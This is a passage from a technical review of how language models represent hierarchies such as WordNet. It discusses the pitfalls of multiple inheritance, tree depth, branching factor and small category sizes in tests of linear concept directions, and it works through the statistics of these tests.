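Random directions scored between 45 and 50 on attributes, and between 33 and 50 on the "is a kind of" relation. A baseline that used simple averages instead of discriminant analysis mostly scored between random directions and the main method, although it beat the main method on the "is a kind of" relation for plants in Mistral-7B, by 60.5 to 57.1. The attribute scores are decent evidence that single directions can pick out categories that overlap without one containing the other, such as fliers and egg-layers. However, the scores depend on GPT-4o's labels, so a mistake that GPT-4o shares with the tested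 model would count as a success.

The evidence for meets is much weaker. Xiong drew 200 pairs of concepts from each domain, each with a shared descendant and a shared ancestor, and ranked candidates for the meet and the join. The method ranked the correct answers higher than the baselines did. But the sampling rule admits nested pairs such as mammal and dog, for which the meet is the more specific concept. In a hierarchy that is nearly a tree, most eligible pairs are likely to be nested. The paper also counts the lowest shared descendant as the correct meet, although the meet in a lattice is the most general one.

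The published examples of meets are also odd. For horse and zebra, the method returned "pony", "stallion" and "foal", although no pony is a zebra. For eagle and falcon, it returned "hawk" and "osprey". The method builds a meet by taking the lower of the two projections for each attribute, so the meet of two similar siblings has a profile much like either of them, and the closest words are other similar animals. A fair test of meets needs pairs that overlap without one containing the other, such as mammal and pet.

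### How common second parents are in WordNet

Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, counted 2,213 noun synsets with more than one parent out of 82,115, or 2.7%. Most of these (1,737) have no children. But 26% of all noun synsets have at least two paths to the root, and one has twelve. The other 60,591 have a single path.

The two percentages differ so much because a noun inherits all of its ancestors' paths to the root. If a general category such as "person" has two parents, every kind of person has at least two paths. Of the 21,524 nouns with several paths, 19,787 are either among the 476 nouns that have both several parents and children, or descended from one of them. A noun's paths can also differ in length. The noun with twelve paths has depths from 8 to 13, so a depth test has no single correct depth for it.

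*Polish and English wordnets* (2014) found that loops are frequent in both databases when one ignores link direction. Frequent loops are consistent with a low rate of second parents, because every additional parent link closes a loop in a hierarchy with a single root.

The rate of multiple inheritance varies by domain. A tree with n nodes has n − 1 links, and Xiong's dataset statistics list more hypernyms (WordNet's term for parents) than that in all five domains. If those figures count only links within the domain, the surplus is 1.8% for animals, 4.5% for plants, 4.9% for food, 7.0% for events and 7.2% for cognition. Xiong attributes the lower scores for events and cognition to their abstract subject matter, but these domains also have the most surplus links, so the comparison can't separate the effect of abstractness from that of multiple inheritance.

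The mammal subtree, by contrast, is almost a strict tree. Anabalón and colleagues found that only one of its 1,182 nouns has two parents. Restricting a study to a subtree also removes second parents that lie outside it. Dog, for example, keeps only one parent in a study of mammals, because its other parent, pet, also covers goldfish and so is excluded. Results on mammals therefore provide almost no evidence about multiple inheritance.

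Anabalón and colleagues made these counts because they wanted to embed WordNet exactly in a non-Euclidean space. They treat each concept as a point in the flat spacetime of special relativity, with two dimensions of space and one of time. A concept's ancestors lie in its past, close enough for a light signal from them to reach it, and its parent is the ancestor with the shortest spacetime interval to the concept. If two ancestors have almost exactly the same interval, both count as parents. They report a perfect embedding of the mammal subtree, including its one noun with two parents, but for the full set of nouns they kept only one path for each noun. An algorithm fitted the coordinates to WordNet's links, so the result shows what such a space can hold and isn't evidence about language models.

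### Turning the graph into a tree

Researchers who need a strict tree have to remove extra parents. Nava and Wyart keep one parent for each synset, choosing the one that places it deepest below the root and breaking ties alphabetically. They then remove every synset that doesn't meet their vocabulary criteria and attach its children to the nearest ancestor that does.

The rule is reproducible and keeps every eligible synset, but it favours whichever branch has more levels. If mammal sits below vertebrate and pet sits directly below animal, dog stays under mammal and loses its link to pet. The path from dog to pet is then longer because it must pass through animal. If the researcher also takes category members from the forced tree, dog becomes a non-member of pet. Its expected projection in the membership test would then be 0, and a model that correctly gave 1 would score lower. Removing unwanted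 synsets distorts distances in the opposite direction by shortening long chains.

The conversion seems to do little harm to averages over many pairs. Nava and Wyart found that co-occurrence declines roughly exponentially with distance in both the original graph and the forced tree. The tree also keeps their theory consistent, because the theory assumes vectors whose dot products fall exponentially with distance. Such vectors always exist for a tree but may not exist for a graph with multiple inheritance. At the rate of decline that Nava and Wyart fitted, they exist when two parents with a common grandparent share up to 11 children, but not when they share 12.

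Dropping every noun with several parents directly removes only 2.7% of nouns, but 476 of these have children, and dropping them cuts off their descendants. A researcher must either reattach those descendants or drop them too, and keeping only nouns with a single path removes 26% of the hierarchy. This also biases the sample, because it removes the overlaps between categories and leaves the nouns that are easiest to fit into nested groups.

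A third option is to duplicate a concept, with one copy of "dog" under "mammal" and another under "pet". This preserves every link and produces a strict tree with one node for each path. Anabalón and colleagues' counts imply that WordNet's noun hierarchy would grow from 82,115 nodes to 111,557. But both copies of "dog" have the same unembedding vector, so the distance between them is always zero, while the tree places them four steps apart. A distance test would count this as an error in any model. One copy can also end up in the training data and another in the test data, so that the test includes a vector used in the fit.

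| Method | Noun synsets or copies | Steps from dog to pet, if both parents are children of animal |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 82,115 | 1 |
| Keep one parent (here mammal) | 82,115 | 3 |
| Keep only nouns with a single path | 60,591 | dog is gone |
| Duplicate | 111,557 | 1 from one copy, 3 from the other |

Keeping only one parent per concept is probably the best choice for a distance test, provided the membership lists still come from the original graph. A learned map from child to parent can use the original graph if the score counts either parent as correct.

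### Second parents as a harder test

There is a good case for keeping multiple inheritance in membership tests rather than pruning the graph to a strict tree. Sorting words into nested clusters produces a strict tree, so a model that only grouped similar words could do well on one. Nested clusters can put "dog" with the mammals or with the pets, but not with both unless one group contains the other. Linear representation predicts that "dog" projects fully on both the mammal and pet vectors. A model without this linear structure is therefore less likely to pass a test that includes multiple inheritance, which makes the test more informative.

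The overlap creates the problem of shared words described earlier, since "dog" and "cat" would contribute to the estimates for both mammal and pet. A researcher can avoid this by estimating the pet vector from pets that aren't mammals, such as goldfish, canaries and tortoises, and then projecting mammals onto it. "Dog" and "hamster" should have projections near 1, and "wolf" and "whale" near 0. General similarity among mammals can't explain the difference, because all four test words name mammals. Word statistics still could explain it, because people write about owning dogs and goldfish in similar terms.

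A useful control would be to compare real second parents in WordNet with the same number of random ones. A model that represents the real hierarchy should pass on the real parents and fail on the random ones. Researchers could adapt a design from *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications* (2023). For experiments on artificial text, the paper builds a tree of nouns, then creates a second hierarchy by choosing five pairs of nodes at different levels and making the higher node of each pair a direct parent of the lower one. Both versions contain the same nouns, so a difference in scores comes from the added links. The paper predicts that the version with added links will be harder.

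Researchers should also report results for links to second parents separately. These links are about 2.6% of the total in the full noun hierarchy, so overall accuracy could reach 97% even if every one of them were wrong. For distance tests on the original graph, the benchmark should be the best fit the graph allows, since zero error may be impossible. Plants are more promising than mammals for testing multiple inheritance, with around 350 surplus links by Xiong's figures, enough to split into fitting and test sets.

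## Depth and branching factor

A strict tree can still be too shallow or too narrow to test much. For example, a tree with only "animal" and its children "mammal" and "bird" gives a distance test just two path lengths, and random guessing picks the right child half the time. Adding levels provides more path lengths, while adding children to each category makes a correct guess less likely. Both use up more of the available words.

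### What another level adds

A hierarchy with only a parent and its children lets a researcher test membership and the right angle at each link. Nesting produces much of that right angle, so most of the evidence comes from membership. Distances add little because the only path lengths are one step from parent to child and two steps between siblings, and random vectors and their average nearly reproduce them. Suppose ten children have unrelated vectors of squared length d, and the parent's vector is their mean. Each child then has a squared distance of about 0.9d from the parent and 2d from each sibling, a ratio of 2.2, which is close to the tree's ratio of 2.

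This coincidence no longer holds when the tree has a second level of links. If a grandparent has ten such parents and its vector is the mean of theirs, the squared distance from parent to grandparent is about 0.09d. That is a tenth of the squared distance from child to parent, but the two should be equal to match the tree.

The second level also allows a test of whether refinements add up, that is, whether successive steps down a branch are at right angles. A chain of two links has one such pair of steps, a chain of three links has three pairs, and a chain of four has six. (This test too needs independent samples of words.)

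Depth also makes it possible to test whether one learned linear map works at every level. The test needs at least two levels of links, so that a researcher can fit the map on steps such as mammal to animal and apply it to steps such as dog to mammal.

Depth also strengthens a control that shuffles the vectors within one tree. A parent with two children has six possible arrangements of its three vectors, and two of them, the original and the one that swaps the children, leave the hierarchy intact. A third of the shuffles would therefore score as well as the original arrangement, even if its score were perfect. In a binary tree of depth 2, with seven nodes, only 8 of the 5,040 arrangements leave the hierarchy intact.

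### What another child adds

If a test asks which of b siblings a word belongs to, random guessing is right 1/b of the time. An accuracy of 60% is therefore only slightly above chance with two siblings (50%), but three times chance with five (20%).

More siblings also make the test of the geometry stricter. The vectors of b siblings, measured from their mean, can differ in up to b − 1 independent directions, or contrasts. Two siblings have one contrast, so they can only form a line segment. Suppose a model places "infant", "child" and "adult" at 0, 1 and 2 along a single age direction. A researcher who tests only "infant" and "adult" can't distinguish this scale from two separate categories. Adding "child" distinguishes them, because it lies between the other two on a scale but forms a third corner in a simplex.

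Three noisy points almost never lie exactly on a line, so the researcher should compare the sizes of the contrasts. The second contrast is zero for an evenly spaced scale and as large as the first for an equilateral triangle. Having only two siblings also makes the usual angle test uninformative, because subtracting their mean leaves any two vectors pointing in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1.

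### Why principal components follow the tree

The most detailed account of how depth and branching shape word vectors comes from Nava and Wyart, who start from word statistics. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j near each other in text, and P_i and P_j the probabilities of the words themselves. The strength of their association is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)].

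This is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they occur together three times as often as that, and never more than 2. Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors from neighbouring words, produces vectors whose dot products approximate M.

The theory's central assumption is that M_ij depends only on the number of steps between i and j in the hierarchy, and that it is positive and falls with every step. To check this, Nava and Wyart counted words in English Wikipedia and sampled 5,000 pairs of WordNet nouns at each distance from zero to six steps. The averages fitted

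M ≈ 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × steps),

so each extra step divides the association by about 3.4. It is 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for siblings and 0.014 for words four steps apart. The decline also appeared among pairs whose lowest shared ancestor had the same depth, so it isn't just an effect of how general that ancestor is. These are averages, however, and the theory ignores the scatter of individual pairs around them.

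They use this assumption to derive the principal components of the word vectors, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. Each component corresponds to an eigenvector of M, a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, and the components with the largest eigenvalues come first.

In an example tree, organism has the children plant and animal, plant has flower and tree, and animal has bird and fish. The vector with +1 for bird, −1 for fish and 0 for every other word is an eigenvector of M. Every other word, such as flower, is equally far from bird and fish, so their contributions cancel and its entry stays 0 when M multiplies the vector. The entry for bird becomes its association with itself minus its association with fish, 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80, and the entry for fish becomes −1.80. M therefore multiplies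 the whole vector by 1.80.

A contrast between the plant and animal branches works in the same way, because organism is equally far from corresponding words on the two sides. The rest of the proof concerns the order. The matrix that determines the eigenvalues for a split between taller branches contains the matrix for shorter branches as its top-left corner. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than that of such a corner, so broad splits come before fine ones. With the fitted rate of decline, the formulas give these values for the seven words:

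| Eigenvalue | Pattern over the words |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | The same sign for all seven |
| 2.71 | Plant, flower and tree against animal, bird and fish |
| 1.80 | Flower against tree |
| 1.80 | Bird against fish |
| 1.73, 1.20, 1.06 | Patterns that change sign between levels |

The theorem extends to trees with any fixed branching factor. If every category above the lowest level has b children, each has b − 1 independent contrasts with identical eigenvalues, and the contrasts are again ordered from coarse to fine. Because the eigenvalues are identical, the siblings are equally spread in all b − 1 directions and form a regular simplex. Word statistics alone therefore predict the simplex too. A test with three or more siblings can distinguish a simplex from a scale, but it doesn't show whether the simplex comes from the model's way of choosing words or from the statistics of its training text.

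If the branching factor varies between levels but is uniform within each level, the contrasts still separate cleanly, though the published proof of their order covers only a fixed b. In an irregular tree, the separation is only approximate. For example, if bird gains a child, owl, and fish has none, then in a contrast of bird and owl against fish, the contributions of bird and fish to organism can cancel, but owl's contribution remains. Multiplying by M then spreads the pattern beyond the animal branch, so it is no longer an eigenvector. Nava and Wyart treat real WordNet trees as perturbed versions of symmetrical ones. The approximation should hold best for broad splits, because small perturbations mainly mix patterns with similar eigenvalues. In the example, the eigenvalues 1.80 and 1.73 are close together, while 2.71 is well separated from its neighbours.

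### The test on 15-word trees

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart first reduced WordNet to a strict tree by keeping one parent per synset. For each root word, they then sampled up to 5,000 perfect binary trees of depth 3, each with one root, two children, four grandchildren and eight leaves. Every node had to be a noun that is a single token in Gemma 2B. For each tree, they compared the dot products between its 15 word vectors with those the fitted formula predicts.

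They didn't compare eigenvectors one by one. Flower-against-tree and bird-against-fish have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two is an equally valid eigenvector. Instead they compared the spaces spanned by the first k eigenvectors:

g(k) = (1/k) ‖U_kᵀ V_k‖²

Here the columns of U_k are the first k measured eigenvectors, the columns of V_k are the first k predicted ones, and the squared double bars mean the sum of all squared entries. g(k) is 1 if the two sets of columns span the same space, and averages k/15 for a random space. Summing g(k) − k/15 over k from 1 to 15 gives each tree one score, which is at most 7.

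Two shuffles served as controls. One reassigned vectors across the whole vocabulary, so a position in an organism tree might receive the vector of a word for furniture. The other rearranged the 15 vectors within each tree. The second is the harder control because it keeps any similarity among the 15 words and destroys only their order in the hierarchy.

Word2vec vectors and Gemma's whitened unembedding vectors scored above both shuffles for trees under "organism", for trees under "cognition", and across the eligible roots generally. Gemma's unembedding vectors also did so without whitening. Hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma and of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, also scored above the controls, but by much less.

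This is good evidence that the arrangement of the words matters, not just their common topic. But it is narrower than 5,000 trees per root suggests, because only 21 root words supported a tree of depth 3, and trees from one root share that root and often many other words. At depth 2, 144 roots qualified, and the scores beat the within-tree shuffle for most but not all of them. The experiment also didn't test the prediction that the b − 1 contrasts have equal eigenvalues, because every tree was binary and a binary split has only one contrast.

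The seven-word tree also shows why Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence vectors nearly pass the parent-child orthogonality test. With single-word vectors, the cosine between bird minus animal and animal is −0.60, so the two are not orthogonal. If each category's vector is the mean over its own word and all its descendants, the cosine between animal minus organism and organism is about −0.02. The two branches are mirror images, so averaging over them gives a right angle, except for a small deviation caused by including the parent's own word. Neither depth nor branching rules out word statistics as the source of the right angle.

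### One map for each level

There are rarely enough single-token nouns to fill a large regular tree. Sakata and colleagues avoided this limit by using hidden states, so they could build much wider hierarchies. In each of their five domains, every node has one parent. The table shows the number of nodes at each depth, with the average number of children per parent in brackets.

| Depth | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
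|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 (5) | 4 (4) | 6 (6) | 6 (6) | 6 (6) |
| 2 | 22 (4.4) | 25 (6.3) | 35 (5.8) | 21 (3.5) | 87 (14.5) |
| 3 | 263 (12) | 219 (8.8) | 224 (6.4) | 235 (11.2) | 461 (5.3) |
| 4 | 27,971 (106) | 4,464 (20.4) | – | – | – |

For locations, the levels below the root are continents, regions, countries and cities. The step from depth 1 to the root is uninformative because every continent has the same parent. Excluding this step, locations and research topics have three informative steps, and the other domains have two.

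Sakata and colleagues fitted the map for each step from only eight child-parent pairs and split the data by whole branches below the root. In the locations hierarchy, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. A random split could have put Cairo in the fitting data and Alexandria in the test data, so a map could have succeeded by learning something specific to Egypt. Splitting by branch requires enough children at the root. With only two continents, one would be used for fitting and the other for testing, and a test limited to the held-out branch would have only one possible answer at the top step.

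Besides accuracy, they measured causality, or whether the directions affect what the model predicts. They took the hidden state of a child in the hierarchy, such as Silvassa, a city in India, then subtracted the direction for "part of India" and added the one for "part of Japan" at every layer. The edit succeeds if the model then gives Japan a higher probability than India. It succeeded for Silvassa, but the same kind of edit failed to make the model favor "tennis player" over "basketball player" for LeBron James.

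The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. The second column counts the parents remaining at the lowest step after removing facts the model got wrong in a quiz. The last column comes from a rerun with short "is a" or "is part of" prompts instead of multiple-choice questions.

| Domain | Parents at the lowest step | Accuracy | Causality | Causality with short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 18 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
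| Persons | 33 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Organisms | 48 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Research topics | 140 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Locations | 168 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The maps beat both baselines in every domain. A linear classifier reached accuracies of 0.36 to 0.72, even though its training data included some of the test data, and directions made by averaging the children's vectors reached 0.29 to 0.47. The changes in the last column are large enough that differences in causality between domains aren't good evidence that some domains are more linear than others.

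The two deepest domains have the lowest accuracy, but this is weak evidence that depth makes hierarchies harder to recover, because they also have the most parents to choose from. Among the three shallower domains, accuracy falls as the number of parents rises. Sakata and colleagues corrected for chance when they plotted accuracy level by level, but the averages in the table combine levels with very different odds of guessing correctly. The averages also give every level equal weight. With 22 regions and almost 28,000 cities, one region counts for about as much as a thousand cities. Trees generally have this problem, since their upper levels contain few categories and so provide few test cases.

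The study also tested each domain's maps on the other domains. Accuracy stayed relatively high for many pairs, but causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs the edits almost never worked. A map fitted on locations may thus match athletes with their sport without containing the directions the model uses to predict the sport. This may be because the hidden states of a child and its parent are already similar, and many maps preserve that similarity. The causality scores are the better evidence here, and they suggest that each domain has its own subspace.

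The transfer experiments swapped domains but not levels, so they don't show whether the map from city to country would also take a country to its region. In plots of the concept directions, depths separated clearly within each branch. But the directions at each depth came from a different map, so the method may have caused some of the separation.

Finally, Sakata and colleagues compared the overall shape of each domain's set of directions using persistent homology, which records how clusters and loops appear and vanish as one connects points at increasing distances. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. Some of this gap may be due to processing, because the concept directions had passed through the fitted maps and been rescaled to length 1, while the ordinary nouns' vectors came straight from the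 hidden layer.

### Depth and distance in artificial trees

In real vocabulary, a deeper hierarchy also has different words, so it is hard to vary depth alone. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead put a small artificial binary tree in the prompt, labelled its nodes with random numbers and asked the model for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes with a third node to visit afterwards. Because the labels are random, the results can't be explained by related words occurring together in the training text. However, the model reads the hierarchy from the prompt, so the experiment tests its working representation of a tree, not its stored knowledge of concepts.

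The main data set had 1,000 problems, 917 on trees of depth 2 and the rest on trees of depth 1. As each model wrote out its path, the researchers recorded the hidden state at every node. They reduced the states to ten principal components, then fitted two probes, a linear map to predict the distance between nodes and a direction to predict depth. The largest model, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved 88.5% of the problems exactly. In that model, both probes did better than versions with shuffled nodes.

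Dawes and colleagues then tested the probes on trees of depth 3 and 4, some with up to half of their nodes removed. Predicted distances still correlated strongly with the true ones in the middle and late layers, although the absolute errors were larger. The correlation for depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest that a model can compute distance from the local arrangement of nodes, while depth requires a stable reference to the root.

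A simpler explanation may be that the distance probe reads each number's position in the written answer. Half of the problems asked for a single shortest path, where the distance between two nodes equals the number of places between them in the answer, so a probe could do well on these problems using position alone. Position would still match distance on longer paths in deeper trees, but it would not predict depth, because a path often goes up towards the root and then down. It would also explain why the distance probe worked better on correct answers than on wrong ones, in which position and tree distance no longer match. Shuffling the nodes breaks both relations, so that control can't distinguish between them. A better control would use the problems with backtracking to compare pairs of nodes that are equally far apart in the answer but not in the tree.

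The ranking of the two probes also reverses on other tasks. On questions about leaves and common ancestors from HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical reasoning, the best correlation was 0.91 for depth and 0.37 for distance. On the reasoning steps in school mathematics problems, it was 0.49 for depth and 0.29 for distance. So models probably do not represent distance more robustly than depth in general.

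When Dawes and colleagues deleted the probes' directions from the hidden states, the 14-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems. The drop was about as large as after deleting the first six principal components of its reasoning text. The model evidently uses something in those directions, but it may be position in the answer, which would also be useful for writing out a path.

The experiment provides little evidence about branching. Any shortest path can lie on a straight line, however many children each node has, so fitting these distances is much easier than fitting a whole hierarchy. A useful extension would keep the random labels but use a tree with three or more children per node and query the nodes in no particular order.

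### Steps of unequal size

Both the theory and the distance tests count every link as one step, but some links broaden a category far more than others. WordNet has seven links between dog and animal, passing through canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate. The step from vertebrate to chordate adds only a few sea creatures, such as sea squirts, while the step from chordate to animal adds all insects, molluscs and worms. A model could sensibly place chordate very close to vertebrate and far from animal, but a distance test would count both distances as errors.

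If all branches in the location data were equally large, naming the continent would convey log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of information. Naming the region within it would convey 2.1 bits, the country 3.6 and the city 6.7. The last step would therefore convey roughly three times as much information as the first.

A fitted matrix can hide some of the differences in step length. If each link has its own direction, the matrix can stretch short steps and shrink long ones until all are equal. It can do so only for directions that appeared in the fitting data, so unequal steps mainly lower the score on held-out concepts. Alternatively, the researcher can allow for unequal steps by giving the links different lengths in the target. The construction that fits every tree exactly still works, with a step of length √w for a link of length w. The test is circular unless the link lengths come from a source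 other than the model's vectors, such as the information measure above.

Uneven depth is a bigger problem for maps specific to one level, because such a map assumes that all the steps it covers are of the same kind. This is reasonable for cities and countries, and for the organisms that Sakata and colleagues arranged by biological rank. Raw WordNet depth doesn't support this assumption, because one branch may pass through six intermediate categories where another has one.

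Removing intermediate categories changes the distances again. After requiring single-token nouns and filtering out ambiguous words, Nava and Wyart had 11,735 synsets left, about one in seven of WordNet's noun synsets. If mammal were the only category left between dog and animal, the distance would fall from seven steps to two. A branch that started with only two steps might not change.

Such removals make a tree wider as well as shallower. Suppose mammal has the children dog and cat, and bird has the child owl. If mammal and bird are removed, dog, cat and owl all become children of animal. Dog and owl are then two steps apart instead of four, the same distance as dog and cat. The model's vectors may still place dog nearer to cat than to owl, but scoring against the shortened hierarchy counts this correct information as error. A researcher who has to drop a category's name can avoid the problem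 by keeping the original path lengths as targets and leaving the unnamed category out of the scoring.

### The price in words

A regular tree with b children per category and depth L has b^L categories at its lowest level. If each needs m words for a membership test, the whole tree needs

b^L × m words.

With m = 50, the minimum in Park and colleagues' experiment, the total rises quickly:

| Children per category (b) | Depth (L) | Lowest-level categories | Words needed |
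|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 400 |
| 3 | 4 | 81 | 4,050 |
| 5 | 3 | 125 | 6,250 |
| 4 | 4 | 256 | 12,800 |
| 5 | 4 | 625 | 31,250 |

Nava and Wyart found 17,566 WordNet nouns that are single tokens in Gemma. Even if every noun could be used, the last tree would have only 28 words per category, which is too few. There are enough nouns for a tree with four children per node and depth 4, but not after the filter that left 11,735. Plurals and capitalised forms raise the counts but add little independent evidence. Nouns also don't divide evenly among categories, so the practical limit is lower than this arithmetic suggests.

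For a fixed number of words, a hierarchy can have more levels or more children per category. The number of independent sibling contrasts is the same either way, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Each category above the lowest level contributes b − 1 contrasts, and these sum to b^L − 1, one less than the number of lowest-level categories. The table compares four ways of arranging 64 lowest-level categories, each of which needs 3,200 words and has 63 contrasts.

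| Children per category | Depth | Chance of guessing the right child | Contrasts among siblings | Pairs of steps on each path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 50% | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 25% | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 12.5% | 7 | 1 |
| 64 | 1 | 1.6% | 63 | 0 |

The binary tree has many steps to compare, but researchers can't distinguish a simplex from a scale at any of its splits. They can in the flat hierarchy, but they can't test whether refinements add up. A hierarchy with four children per parent and three levels allows both tests, and is probably the best use of 3,200 words unless a researcher is interested in only one of them.

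Tests that use one vector per category need far fewer words. A tree with five children per category and depth 4 has 781 categories, so it needs 781 names instead of 31,250 words. The obstacle is then how the vocabulary's categories branch, and the number of usable roots drops from 144 at depth 2 to 21 at depth 3. A perfect binary tree needs two children at every node above the leaves, each with a complete subtree of its own, so a single missing name can rule out a tree.

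Using hidden states removes the single-token limit, so the location hierarchy kept 25,037 cities for Llama 3.1 8B after the quiz. Almost all the extra names were cities, though. The hierarchy still had only 22 regions and five continents, so it can test the step from city to country thoroughly but can barely test the step from region to continent.

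## Category size and balance

Park and colleagues require at least 50 words per category. A category of that size has far fewer words than Gemma-2B's vectors have dimensions, so a hyperplane (the counterpart of a line in higher dimensions) can separate the words used in the fit from all others, whatever the words mean. Such a category is also a tiny fraction of the vocabulary, which makes several common scores misleading.

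### Why the training words separate

Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 says how often a hyperplane can separate two groups of points. There are 2^N ways to label N points as members or non-members. If the points lie in general position in d dimensions (in a plane, this means that no three are on one line), a hyperplane can separate the members from the non-members in exactly

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

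of these labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that put opposite corners together.

For points in general position, the number of linearly separable labellings depends only on the number of points, N, and the dimension, d. When N is at most d + 1, every labelling is separable, so 2,049 words in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions can be divided in any way. With 4,098 words, exactly half of the labellings are separable. The proportion falls sharply around that point, from 99.9% for 3,900 words to 0.1% for 4,300.

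*The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) shows that, for large samples with equally likely random labels, separation is almost certain if the dimension is more than half the number of points and almost impossible if it is less. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) shows that separation can persist in much larger samples when the labels depend strongly on the vectors. Separating 10,000 words split evenly between two categories would therefore be evidence of structure, but separating 2,000 would not.

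Cover's theorem seems to make separation impressive in a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, where almost no labellings are separable. But most labellings divide the vocabulary roughly in half, and a category contains perhaps a few dozen words. For small subsets, the relevant result comes from Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*. They studied the convex hull of N random Gaussian points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If k of the points are the corners of a face of this shape, some hyperplane touches the shape only at that face, and moving it slightly inwards cuts off exactly those k points. For large N and k, a typical subset of k points forms a face if

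d > 2k ln(N/d).

With d = 2,048 and N = 256,000, N/d is 125 and its natural logarithm is 4.83, so the condition holds for k up to 212. A stricter condition, d > 2ek ln(N/(2√π d)), holds for k up to 105 and makes it overwhelmingly likely that every subset of size k forms a face.

Both formulas are limits for large sizes, and the stricter one is too generous at finite sizes. *Exponential bounds implying construction of compressed sensing matrices* (Donoho and Tanner, 2008) gives bounds for specific sizes, using some constants checked numerically rather than proved. The table applies the formulas and these bounds to Gemma-2B's dimensions and vocabulary.

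| Random subsets that a hyperplane can cut off | Limit formula | Finite-size bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all subsets (at least 99% for the finite bound) | up to 212 words | up to 107 words |
| Every subset (with 99% probability for the finite bound) | up to 105 words | up to 59 words |

These figures are conservative, because a hyperplane can also cut off some subsets that don't form a face. So if the vocabulary consisted of random vectors, a researcher could pick any 50 words and almost certainly find a hyperplane that separates them from the other 255,950.

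Even a simple average can do this for slightly fewer words. If the category's vector is the mean of 35 random vectors and the projections are scaled as in the membership test, the 35 words average 1 and all other words average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 in both groups. The lowest of the 35 should be around 0.7 and the highest of the others around 0.6, so a cut-off between them usually separates the groups perfectly.

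Real token vectors aren't Gaussian, and near-duplicates make some arbitrary subsets harder to separate, such as one that includes "dog" but not "Dog". The result is therefore only a guide to real vocabularies. It still shows that separating the training words of a small category is no evidence of linear representation, so the evidence has to come from held-out members.

### How many held-out words are enough

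Under Park and colleagues' 70/30 split, a category of 50 words leaves 15 for testing. If a probe (a classifier fitted to the model's vectors) recognises 12 of them, its accuracy on members is 0.8, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/15), or about 0.10. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.55 to 0.93.

| Words in the category | Held-out words (30%) | Standard error at an accuracy of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
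| 50 | 15 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.05 |
| 600 | 180 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 0.016 |

Fifteen held-out words are enough to reject the shuffled control but too few to rank categories. If the vectors were random and the estimate were the mean of 35 other words, their average projection would be 0 with a standard error of about 0.03, so an average near 1 rules out chance. But if one category scores 0.8 and another 0.6, the difference has a standard error of 0.16 and could easily be noise.

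If the 15 words are really five nouns in three inflected forms each, and the forms of each noun succeed or fail together, the standard error rises to 0.18. A researcher should put all forms of a noun on the same side of the split and count nouns rather than forms.

Cross-validation improves the estimate with little extra computation. The researcher divides the category into five parts, for example, and holds out each in turn, so that each of the 50 words is tested once. The standard error then falls to about 0.06, or slightly more because the five fits share most of their data. Raising the minimum category size also helps, but it removes the most specific categories first.

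Small categories also produce a bias that more test words don't remove. Suppose each word's vector has a squared length of 2,000, of which 200 comes from a component that all members share and 1,800 is particular to the word. The mean of n words then has an expected squared length of 200 + 1,800/n, while a held-out member's dot product with it averages 200. The scaled projection is therefore about

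200 / (200 + 1,800/n),

which is 0.80 for 35 training words and 0.97 for 350. Both categories have exactly the same geometry, but the smaller one falls further short of 1. Because categories usually shrink towards the bottom of a hierarchy, this could look like a finding that specific concepts are less linear than general ones. Fitting every category on the same number of words removes the false trend. Another solution is to estimate the squared length from dot products between different words, which leaves out the 1,800/n.

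Discriminant analysis is also difficult with small categories, because the covariance matrix of 35 words describes variation in at most 34 directions. Its pseudo-inverse discards all the others, including any direction in which all the words have the same value. Park and colleagues therefore used Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction. When the measured covariance is less reliable, the equal-variance matrix gets more weight and the result is closer to the plain mean. Discriminant analysis may therefore improve little on the plain mean for the smallest categories.

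### One member in a hundred

Suppose a mammal probe accepts 95% of mammals and 1% of other words. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision (the proportion of accepted words that are mammals) is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.01), or 99%.

On a vocabulary of 60,000 words that includes 600 mammals, the same probe accepts 570 mammals but also 594 of the 59,400 other words, so its precision is 49%. For a category of 50 words among 256,000, its precision would be under 2%. These differences in precision come only from the proportion of members, because the probe and the vectors are the same.

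Other scores for the probe look very different:

| Score with 600 mammals among 60,000 words | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over all words | 98.96% |
| Accuracy of a rule that rejects every word | 99.00% |
| Average of the accuracies on mammals and on other words | 97% |
| Precision | 49% |

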